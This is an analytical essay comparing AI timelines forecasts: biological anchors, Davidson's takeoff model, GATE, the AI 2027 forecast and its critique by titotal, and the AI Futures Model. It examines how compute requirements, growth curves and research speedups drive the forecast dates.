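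With the same DeepMind scaling law, the median dates in the Python version and the interactive version differ by 21 years. Convergence Analysis suspects that Epoch used different estimates for the slowdown factor and text length in the two versions, and generated the requirement distribution differently. The version in which 57% of runs reach transformative AI by 2030 has an even earlier median. The Direct Approach therefore removes the analogy with the brain, but most of the uncertainty about the compute requirement remains and now comes from the slowdown factor and text length, which describe a hypothetical judge.

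### When AI speeds up its own development

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model starts from Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement. Davidson raised it by one order of magnitude, because AI that can automate all cognitive work is harder to build than transformative AI, and cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The central requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The main change is a feedback loop in the model's structure. As training runs grow, AI takes over more of the work in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which makes the next training runs grow faster.

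The second input is the effective-compute gap, which is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between an AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and one that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% point at 10^32 FLOP, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

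The evidence on the size of the gap is weak and gives conflicting estimates. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human intelligence and brain size suggest about two. If 20% of tasks need only short-horizon training and the rest need long-horizon training, the gap is more than five orders. The assumed compute requirement also limits how large the gap can be. If AI needs 10^36 FLOP and developers have already used 3 × 10^24 FLOP without automating close to 20% of tasks, the gap must be under 11.5 orders. Davidson argues from the limits of 2023 systems that it is under 9.

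Davidson's model assumes nearly the same compute requirement as Cotra's, but its median date is 2043, ten years before the 2053 that Davidson cites for Cotra's model. In the best-guess case, pre-AGI systems (those that cannot yet do all cognitive work) account for about six years of the difference by speeding up research and economic growth. Faster growth in spending accounts for about two. The shift comes from the equations and the spending trends, not from assumptions about the brain.

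Davidson also tested the requirement directly by lowering its median from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, which moves the median date from 2043 to 2034. This shift is about two years per order of magnitude, the same as the k/g rule gives for g = 0.5. The rule is inaccurate at other percentiles. The 10th percentile moves by less than three years, from late 2029 to 2027, while the 80th moves by 26 years, from 2070 to 2044. The requirement most affects how much probability the model gives to the second half of the century.

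In Davidson's best-guess scenarios, requirements of about 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP give dates of 2038, 2044 and 2050. These dates are evenly spaced, unlike those in Cotra's model, partly because AI's contribution to research offsets some of the slowdown in other sources of growth. Davidson also widened the gap from three orders of magnitude to four and then six across these scenarios. A wider gap brings the date forward, so the even spacing does not show the effect of the requirement alone.

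#### The gap and the length of takeoff

Davidson measures takeoff from 20% to 100% automation, so it ends roughly at human ability. A simple estimate divides the compute gap between those points by the growth rate, so crossing four orders of magnitude at half an order a year takes eight years. The full model includes more obstacles and gives about 12 years without AI's help, or 5 years with it. The median of 10,000 Monte Carlo runs is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years among runs that reach full automation by 2100.

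The Monte Carlo median is shorter than the best-guess result for two reasons. A low requirement leaves no room for a wide gap, and Davidson also redrew inputs that implied too much automation already, so the median gap in the simulation is 3.3 orders instead of 4. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, so AI has already taken over much of it when takeoff begins. (Davidson also correlated the requirement with the gap.)

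A lower requirement also speeds up takeoff because the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff starts. The developer can then triple that share each year for a while and cross much of the gap just by spending more. In Davidson's simple version of the model, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two to three years to cross, while a gap of four takes eight. Lowering the requirement to 10^31 FLOP shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years and the 90th percentile from 12.5 to 6.1. Davidson varied one input at a time and ranked the requirement first and the gap second in importance for takeoff speed.

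A wider gap lengthens takeoff but makes full automation arrive sooner if the requirement stays fixed. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP, so it starts to help with research earlier than it would with a gap of four. A ranking of this model's inputs is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which output it concerns.

In his all-things-considered forecast, Davidson kept a median takeoff of 3 years but widened the 80% interval to 0.3 to 20 years. The wider interval allows for sudden jumps in ability, which would shorten takeoff, and for delays in collecting data and putting AI to use, which would lengthen it.

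#### Letting the model choose the spending

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's attempt to link AI development to a full model of the economy. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. That compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The user sets the effective compute required for full automation, the returns to research, the limits to hardware efficiency, the cost of expanding production quickly, and how far abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work. AI Futures Project says that GATE, like the Full Takeoff Model, takes its compute requirement from the biological-anchors method, and reports that GATE's median parameters give AGI in 2034.

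Spending follows a fixed rule in Cotra's model, but in GATE an imaginary planner chooses it to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. In the baseline version, the planner knows in advance how much automation a given amount of effective compute will produce. A lower requirement should then shorten the distance and make early investment more attractive, so k and g are no longer independent. In an optional extension, investors are uncertain about the requirement and learn about it from results. Epoch expects this would tend to reduce investment and slow automation.

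The planner invests far more than any real economy does. With the default settings, the model immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The model also lets AI without a body replace human labor in every task, although many tasks would require robots. These choices favor an early date. Other limitations, such as the lack of a separate role for training data, could move the date in either direction. The 2034 date therefore reflects what an ideal investor would do more than it forecasts actual investment.

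### What later data changed

By 2026, Cotra's median of 2050 was well outside the range of most current forecasts. Cotra had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. Alexander attributes the error mainly to underestimating growth in effective compute. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year in the early 2020s, according to Epoch's data. This means that g, the growth in orders of magnitude per year, was 1.03 instead of 0.56, so each order of magnitude took about one year instead of 1.8.

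Both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of computation, but they did not allow for longer training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the 30% they assumed. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared six image-recognition systems and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, expecting slower progress on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat. Even keeping the 16 months would have corrected only about 30% of the error in the algorithmic growth rate. According to Alexander, this is because image recognition was by then an easy task with few large improvements left, while progress at the frontier was faster.

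Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched component, but the model gave it a single value instead of a distribution, as it did for the price trend. Before the error was clear, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that this made the model overconfident. A variance-based analysis of Cotra's inputs would have attributed almost all the uncertainty to the compute requirement, which had a distribution, and none to the growth rate that later proved wrong.

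Updating Davidson's model gives a similar result. According to AI Futures Project, the model originally gave 2040 with Davidson's settings, and newer data on computation and algorithms brings this to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The best-guess date of 2044 above is probably later than 2040 because it leaves out the option of letting an AI think for longer in place of a larger training run, which Davidson estimates saves about five years. Alexander cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox that puts AGI in 2030, and attributes the change to Epoch's growth figures.

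Crox changed both the growth rate and the compute requirement. Faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. To revise the requirement, Crox estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then applied Davidson's assumptions about how much more computation each further share of tasks requires. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028 in the central case, and Crox's overall estimate was around 2030. By these figures, the requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rate. The new requirement depends on the 2.5% figure, which is a guess, and Crox thought anywhere from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

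The faster growth rate also allows a rough check on Cotra's distribution. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 onward, the largest training runs will reach about 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms in early 2027 and 2 × 10^33 in 2030. Transformative AI in 2030 would fit Cotra's distribution well, because the 2030 figure is a little over one order of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. The November 2026 update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues has a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. If such an AI arrived then and counted as transformative, the requirement would be four or five orders of magnitude below Cotra's median, between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Alexander's view that the anchors were roughly right and the growth rate wrong therefore depends on transformative AI arriving around 2030 and not much sooner.

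*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces several inputs to Cotra's model with predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest. With these inputs, the model gave earlier dates for transformative AI than the participants themselves forecast. They may have doubted the model's compute requirement, which they had not been asked to estimate in full, or doubted that enough computation leads promptly to transformative AI.

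### Do the anchors carry any information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that comparisons with biology don't help predict when AI will arrive. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review by Alexander, paraphrases him as expecting that two years before AI arrives, somebody will publish a biologically inspired estimate that it is 30 years away, and that this estimate will be just as informative as Cotra's. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would not produce advanced AI until the 2050s, people would have decades to discover something better.

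The history of such estimates gives this some support. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted AGI in 2010. By 1999, he had moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same kind of comparison and arrived at the late 2020s, which looks much better today. AI Futures Project considers the method's record surprisingly good compared with other predictions at the time. Three forecasters are too few to settle the matter, and Moravec's two dates were 30 years apart.

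Most of the information about the date comes from the two ends of the compute range and the growth rate, and the middle anchors add less. Suppose a forecaster knew only that AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP was too little and that evolution's 10^41 was probably enough, and treated every order of magnitude between them as equally likely. The median would be 10^32 FLOP, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor's median. That is a difference of five years at g = 0.5 and 2.5 years at g = 1. The detailed work on horizon lengths and genomes therefore moves the central date less than the error in algorithmic progress did.

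Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote the report, replied twice. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions the report does not make, both about how people will develop transformative AI and about how closely the compute estimates determine the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the year it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on the date, and cheaper approaches could produce transformative AI sooner.

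This defense supports the claim that transformative AI is likely this century, which needs only the upper anchors and continued growth. It gives much less support to a median of 2050 rather than 2035. On Karnofsky's reading, the method gives an upper limit, so if AI arrived decades before that limit, it would not count against the method, though it would count against the published median.

Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the model mostly amounts to an assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper, since enough growth would make even a repeat of evolution affordable. Alexander replies that the model is still useful because it calculates when this happens, but he agrees with the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs. On Yudkowsky's objection, Alexander notes that no new paradigm had appeared by February 2026 and that progress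 had come largely from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra expected. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was probably too late.

Newer models still include a compute requirement. AI Futures Project argues that benchmark results are now better evidence about it than the brain is, and the AI Futures Model sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

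## Did data or the assumed growth curve produce the AI 2027 timelines forecast?

The AI 2027 timelines forecast started from METR's measurements of time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain. Those measurements provided the starting point and a range for the speed of progress, but they could not show whether progress would accelerate. In one version of the model, the forecast date depended more on the assumed acceleration than on the data. In the other, it depended mostly on estimates of obstacles that nobody had measured.

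In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast's equations and code. The forecasters answered in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, one of which had moved a median by nine months, but rejected most of the other criticisms.

Neither version of the model produced the dates in the AI 2027 story. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that 2027 was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team built the timelines forecast late, mainly to explain its reasoning, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

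### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler version is time-horizon extension. Each run draws a required horizon, a doubling time and a growth curve, then calculates how many months AI would need to reach that horizon if it kept improving at its 2024 pace. The run adds time for AI to become fast and cheap enough to count as a Superhuman Coder. It then shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research, and subtracts the lead that companies' internal models have over public ones.

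The table gives the inputs from Lifland and Jurkovic, with 80% intervals in parentheses. A year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Required horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgment |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Several measured trends, weighed by judgment |
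| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% | Judgment |
| Extra time for speed and cost | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, then a judgmental cut |
| Lead of internal models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgment |
| Uplift to software progress from a Superhuman Coder | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) | Judgment |

Even the doubling time required a choice between trends. METR's data showed a doubling every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward, when there were few models to measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the doubling time was 2.5 months. Getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's central requirement takes 16.3 doublings, which is 114 months at 7 months per doubling and 57 months at 3.5.

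Lifland first required a horizon of six months on real work, timed against the best engineers. He raised it to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and because the people whose times set the task lengths often didn't know the code. On problems from METR's own code, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as those who knew it. Jurkovic reasoned that the people who set the times reach a horizon of only about 90 minutes themselves, so an AI with a one-month horizon could probably do much of the work.

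### A curve that reaches infinity

In the superexponential runs, each doubling takes a fixed fraction α less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, then n doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks toward zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, T₀ ÷ α. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, that time is 45 months, so a run that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite horizon around the start of 2029, even if AI gives researchers no help. This date does not depend on the starting horizon or the requirement, because neither appears in T₀ ÷ α.

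Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(−k), with k = ln 2 ÷ (−ln(1 − α))

For α = 0.1, k is about 6.6, and the horizon doubles each time the months remaining fall by 10%. It grows from 15 minutes to 24 hours of work in the first half of the 45 months, and to nearly 240 years of work by month 40. After month 45 the formula no longer gives real numbers, and when titotal entered the year 2030, the result was −2542 − 11372i. This doesn't affect the simulation, which stops as soon as the horizon reaches the requirement.

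The next table applies the formula to the forecasters' central inputs. It leaves out research speedups and the extra time for speed and cost.

| Start and requirement | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes to 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's interval | 104 months | 41 months |
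| 15 nanoseconds to Lifland's 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The gap between the two forecasters' central requirements shifts the forecast by 28 months with steady doubling, but by less than 8 months on the superexponential curve. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore removes most of the effect of their disagreement about the requirement.

The superexponential curve also makes the overall median earlier, although it accounts for only 45% of Lifland's runs. If all of those runs finished before any of the others, the median run would be at about the 11th percentile of the exponential runs, counting from the fastest. In practice the groups overlap, but the median still falls among unusually fast exponential runs and slow superexponential ones, so it is earlier than the date typical exponential growth would give.

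### The 15-nanosecond test

A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, and titotal included the result in the critique. The median date for a Superhuman Coder moved to 2035, while the most likely date stayed in 2026. An AI that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work can do nothing, so it looks absurd to forecast from that starting point that AI will replace a company's programmers within about ten years.

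AI Futures Project replies that the test lowers the starting time horizon without lengthening the doubling time to match. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should shift to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. By the 10% rule, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years, and getting from there to 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

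This answers the charge of absurdity, but METR's 15-minute figure, the best-measured number in the model, still has little influence on the superexponential runs. The date in those runs depends almost entirely on T₀ and α, and the forecasters chose α by judgment. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defends superexponential growth but agrees that the test exposed a fault. He would start the acceleration only once horizons are at least minutes long.

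The critique also objects that neither α nor the starting horizon had a range. The forecasters were right to say that a range for the starting horizon would barely change the result. If the true figure were 7.5 minutes, steady doubling would take 4.5 months longer. The superexponential curve would take less than one month longer if the first doubling time stayed the same.

The objection about α is stronger. With Lifland's central requirement, the wait is 51 months if α is 0.05, 37 months if it is 0.1, and 22 months if it is 0.2. When Lifland gave α a range in May 2025, the median moved by only one month in each version of the model. Using a single value had therefore made the forecast too narrow without biasing its median much. A different central value would have mattered more, and the April forecast gave no specific reason for choosing 0.1.

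### Can the data identify the curve?

The April forecast cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as evidence for superexponential growth. To test how much the data could show, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely. One used the forecasters' own formula, and its best fit had a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%, close to the forecast's 4.5 months and 10%. That curve therefore described the past reasonably well. But by 2030 it gives an infinite horizon, while the other curve gives a horizon of a few months.

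In the critique, titotal then drew six curves, each of which fits the data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some points. The dates below show when each curve reaches the two forecasters' central requirements. None of the curves is titotal's own forecast.

| Assumed curve | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
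| Each doubling 10% shorter, plus research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration that never reaches infinity | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the 2019–2025 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Changing the requirement moves the forecast date by at most four years, while changing the growth curve moves it from about a year after the critique to never. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fitted well on their own blog.

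New results didn't settle the question quickly either, because whether GPT-5 fit the long-term trend or the faster one depended on the start date. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the doubling time is about 7 months, which matches the long-term trend. Measuring from April 1, when the simulation began, AI Futures Project gets about 4 months, which matches the faster trend. However, that calculation uses 3.2 months for a period that lasted 4.2, and the correct doubling time is 5.3 months.

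A chart that the forecasters published with AI 2027 caused further confusion. Its curve was a simplified illustration that did not come from the simulation. Each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before, whereas the simulation used 10%. Some of the team later compared new AI systems with this curve. The forecasters apologized, and later found that a coding error had also given the curve the wrong shape. They point out that it rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing new systems with it had understated the case for short timelines.

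### Arguments for superexponential growth

By December 2025, the forecasters no longer considered the recent acceleration strong evidence for superexponential growth. They relied on conceptual arguments instead, and concluded that Lifland should have given it a probability above 45%.

One of the original arguments for superexponential growth was wrong. A footnote in the April forecast claimed that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and that correcting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. In titotal's example, the correction has the opposite effect. If older models waited longer for release, they reached their abilities earlier than the chart shows, so the same progress took more time. The forecasters withdrew the argument, and Zvi agrees with titotal on this point.

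Another argument for shrinking doubling times is that people may need fewer new skills to go from a one-month project to a two-month project than from a one-day task to a two-day task. Someone who can carry out a one-month project has probably already learned to plan, divide up the work and correct mistakes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-month step takes roughly 60% as long as the one-day step. AI systems learn differently, however, and titotal doubts that the comparison applies to them, because far more tutorials and examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. Neither side had measurements to support its position.

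Lifland tried to estimate the effect from his own experience of coding, without first checking what his answers implied for α. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks gave an α of about 0.07. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years gave about 0.3. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months under the first value and 15 months under the second. By his own estimates, a constant α makes growth too fast at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple. An α of 0.3 fitted the past badly, and he chose a median of 0.08 for the next model.

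#### Must the horizon become infinite?

The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from METR. If an AI can do every task that expert humans can do, however long, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% time horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

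The April forecast mentioned this argument only in a footnote and gave a reason for doubt: an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people, which would keep the horizon finite. In December, AI Futures Project gave two reasons to expect that the horizon would not stay finite. Longer tasks also give the AI more time and computation, so its success rate could rise with length. Even if the rate fell, it could level off above 80%.

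Lifland illustrates the second possibility with human programmers sped up 100-fold. If they can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognize a correct result, their chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. That chance exceeds 80% when p is above 1.6%.

Part of the disagreement is about what a time horizon measures. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI would only have to match people at everything they can do to have an infinite horizon. If the horizon counted the steps in a task instead, an infinite horizon would mean that no task was too hard for the AI, which is difficult to believe.

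On that definition the argument is sound, but it does not show when the horizon becomes infinite. A forecaster can accept every step and still expect nearly exponential growth for another decade, followed by a sharp upward bend. AI Futures Project considers this conceivable but thinks an earlier, more gradual bend is more likely. The argument therefore justifies giving some weight to superexponential growth, but not the forecast's particular curve, which starts to bend at a horizon of 15 minutes and reaches infinity 45 months later.

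In a later exchange, titotal asked what could physically cause such fast progress. On the forecast's curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI. Companies could not add much computation, data or staff in that time. Most runs stop well before such horizons, but the pace is already hard to explain at Lifland's ten years, where the next doubling takes only 25 days with human researchers working at their 2024 pace.

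### How much did research speedups contribute?

Both versions of the model have a second source of acceleration in every run, including those the forecast calls exponential, because AI helps to build its successors. The effect was large. AI Futures Project puts the median amount of progress needed in the time-horizon version at roughly 60 months at the 2024 pace, but with Lifland's inputs the median date was August 2027, only about 28 months after publication.

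The simulation starts with AI making software progress 1.1 times as fast and ends at the uplift expected from a Superhuman Coder. Lifland intended the part above 1 to grow exponentially between these points:

uplift = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × ((u₁ − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1))^q

Here u₀ is the starting uplift, u₁ is the final uplift, and q is the share of the necessary progress made so far. With u₀ = 1.1 and u₁ = 8.5, the uplift at the halfway point should be 1.87. The code instead used u₀ × (u₁ ÷ u₀)^q, which gives 3.06. Since software counts for half of AI progress in the model, overall progress at the halfway point was 2.03 times its normal speed instead of 1.44.

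titotal found the mistake by running the equations backward. They gave an uplift of about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI tools had slowed research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up software progress by 3% to 30% in 2022–2024. The forecasters had not run this test before publishing. Lifland accepted responsibility for the bug, and fixing it moved the median date later by nine months.

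The fix also changed which growth curve better matched METR's older data. With the bug, the exponential curve matched fairly well and the superexponential one badly. After the fix, the superexponential curve matched well and the exponential one less well than before. The forecasters say this was partly luck and give the comparison limited weight. That seems right, since which curve fits better depends on how much one thinks AI was already helping researchers.

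Peter Johnson, another critic whom the forecasters paid, made the related objection that if AI assistance had already caused the recent acceleration in METR's data, the forecasters could not also use that acceleration as evidence for a curve that excludes AI assistance. The forecasters later decided to rely on conceptual arguments, which avoids counting the same evidence twice but leaves the superexponential curve with even less support from data.

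### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland preferred the second version of the model, benchmarks and gaps, because it treats the obstacles to a Superhuman Coder separately. It starts when AI reaches a high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds up the time needed to close seven remaining gaps and applies the same kind of research speedup.

Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven RE-Bench tasks and set the target score at 1.5, which they considered about the level of the best human after eight hours. The best AI at the time scored roughly 0.6. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2.0, and the curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026.

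The simulation did not use this curve. When titotal read the code, it showed that each forecaster had entered an interval by hand for the date of reaching the target. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The published forecast listed these intervals, which titotal had at first overlooked, but did not make clear that they had replaced the fitted result. Lifland had widened his because he thought the fit understated the uncertainty. His reason is sensible, but as a result the only benchmark data in this part of the forecast influenced the inputs but did not determine them.

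The forecasters and titotal also disagreed about the assumed ceiling of 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve leveled off near the current score, so AI would never reach the target of 1.5. The forecasters have the better case here, because the best human attempts had already scored above 1.5 and a short series of scores is not enough to estimate where a logistic curve will flatten. They conceded that the result is insensitive to the ceiling only within the range they tested, since AI would never reach the target if the ceiling were below 1.5.

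The table shows the median size of each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | Time-horizon trend with judged end points |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 | Trend in METR's tasks |
| Work without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | RE-Bench results with and without feedback, then judgment |
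| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Judgment |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Judgment |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | Price trends |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Judgment |

Adding the medians gives 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch, though these sums understate the median totals because the distributions are skewed. FutureSearch roughly accepts the benchmark forecast in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, so its later date comes from its estimates of the gaps.

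Lifland's estimate for working without feedback shows how these numbers came about. He guessed that losing automatic scores would add 1 to 18 months, then multiplied by 2 to 10 because real tasks are much harder to evaluate than RE-Bench tasks with the scores removed. He then kept only 10% to 50% of the result, because an AI capable of large coding projects would already have learned part of the skill. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges and used its answer, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed about right to him.

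The growth curve matters much less in this version. By the time AI reaches the RE-Bench target, its horizon is a few hours, and the next milestone requires only about 90 hours, which is five doublings away. With the forecasters' median doubling time of 3 months for this stage, exponential growth takes 15 months and superexponential growth takes 12. The forecasters had shortened the doubling time from 4.5 to 3 months in every run, partly to allow for superexponential growth, and titotal objected that this made no sense in the exponential runs. The forecasters agreed that they had handled this badly but thought it made little difference to the results.

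Research speedups had a larger effect. With Lifland's inputs, titotal found that removing them moved the median date four years later but hardly changed the most likely date. That four-year shift depends largely on an uplift that the forecasters estimated by judgment, and these runs still contained the interpolation bug. Assuming some speedup is clearly reasonable, since AI was already helping researchers, but its size is much less certain.

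The forecasters eventually agreed that the RE-Bench part served little purpose. They blamed this partly on time pressure and left the part out of their next model.

### What the corrections changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson. The revision moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median of the benchmarks-and-gaps version from December 2028 to March 2030. The interpolation fix then moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. Together, the corrections added 27 months to the time-horizon median and lowered the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

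Most of the 27 months came from correcting how the model handled research speedups. Besides the nine-month bug, Lifland had not properly accounted for how software improvements become harder to find, and fixing this added about 13 months. He also let superexponential growth begin partway through a run, because he thought the case for it was stronger at long horizons. In the revised version, 25% of runs are superexponential from the start and others become so as their horizons lengthen. This change added another five months. titotal saw no justification for the delayed switch, though it fits the arguments about long tasks better than a curve that always starts accelerating at a 15-minute horizon.

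AI Futures Project describes the revision as substantial but normal for such an uncertain subject, and notes that a 30% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 is still considerable. That probability depends on the assumed growth curve. In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that ruling out superexponential growth, other than any caused by AI's help with research, would make a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely. The forecast with a median of August 2027 and the one with a median of November 2029 both used the same METR measurements, a 15-minute horizon and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.

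## What happens when the model stays fixed and only the inputs change?

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 models in December 2025, is a good test of the effect of inputs because several forecasters run the same equations with their own inputs. At launch, Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs gave a median arrival date of late 2029 for the Automated Coder (AC), and Eli Lifland's gave late 2030. Both have revised their inputs since, and Brendan Halstead added a third set in August 2026.

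### From a time horizon to a date

The model uses METR's time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. It first simulates progress with human researchers alone. The simulation matches each date to a level of effective compute, so the model can plot time horizon against effective compute instead of date. It then extends that trend until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks an AC needs.

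Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes c orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes q times as much as the one before. Then n doublings take

c × (1 − q^n) ÷ (1 − q)

orders of magnitude, or c × n if q is exactly 1. This is the same series as in the AI 2027 forecast, with effective compute in place of months. Lifland's central value for q is 0.92. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought an AC needed a horizon of 3 years of work, while Lifland's figure was about 125 years.

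The table gives a rough calculation, done outside the model, of how many orders of magnitude these choices imply. It starts from a horizon of half an hour, close to GPT-5's 26 minutes, and a first doubling time of 5.5 months. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so c is 0.46.

| Required horizon | Every doubling equally hard (q = 1) | Each doubling 8% easier (q = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 | 3.6 |
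| 3 years | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 125 years | 8.7 | 4.5 |

Next, the automation schedule sets the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It is a logistic curve that has to match the forecaster's estimate of present coding uplift and reach 100% at the AC requirement. So that it can reach 100%, the curve levels off at 105% by default, a number that Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary in METR's note on the simpler model.

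The simulation then runs forward, including AI's contribution. Human and AI coders implement experiments, which also need computation. The experiments improve software efficiency, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the coding. Several assumptions limit this feedback. Tasks substitute for one another only weakly, so those still beyond AI hold back the rest. Quadrupling the coding labor helps only about as much as making every coder twice as fast. With Lifland's inputs, AI speeds up software research just 1.1-fold at the start, so the feedback adds little in the first years.

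Computation and staff grow at rates set outside the feedback loop, and both rates fall over time. Kwa approximates the model's later projections with computation that doubles in 2030 but grows only 1.25-fold a year by 2058. An input that delays the AC into the 2030s therefore pushes the remaining progress into a period of slower growth, which delays it further.

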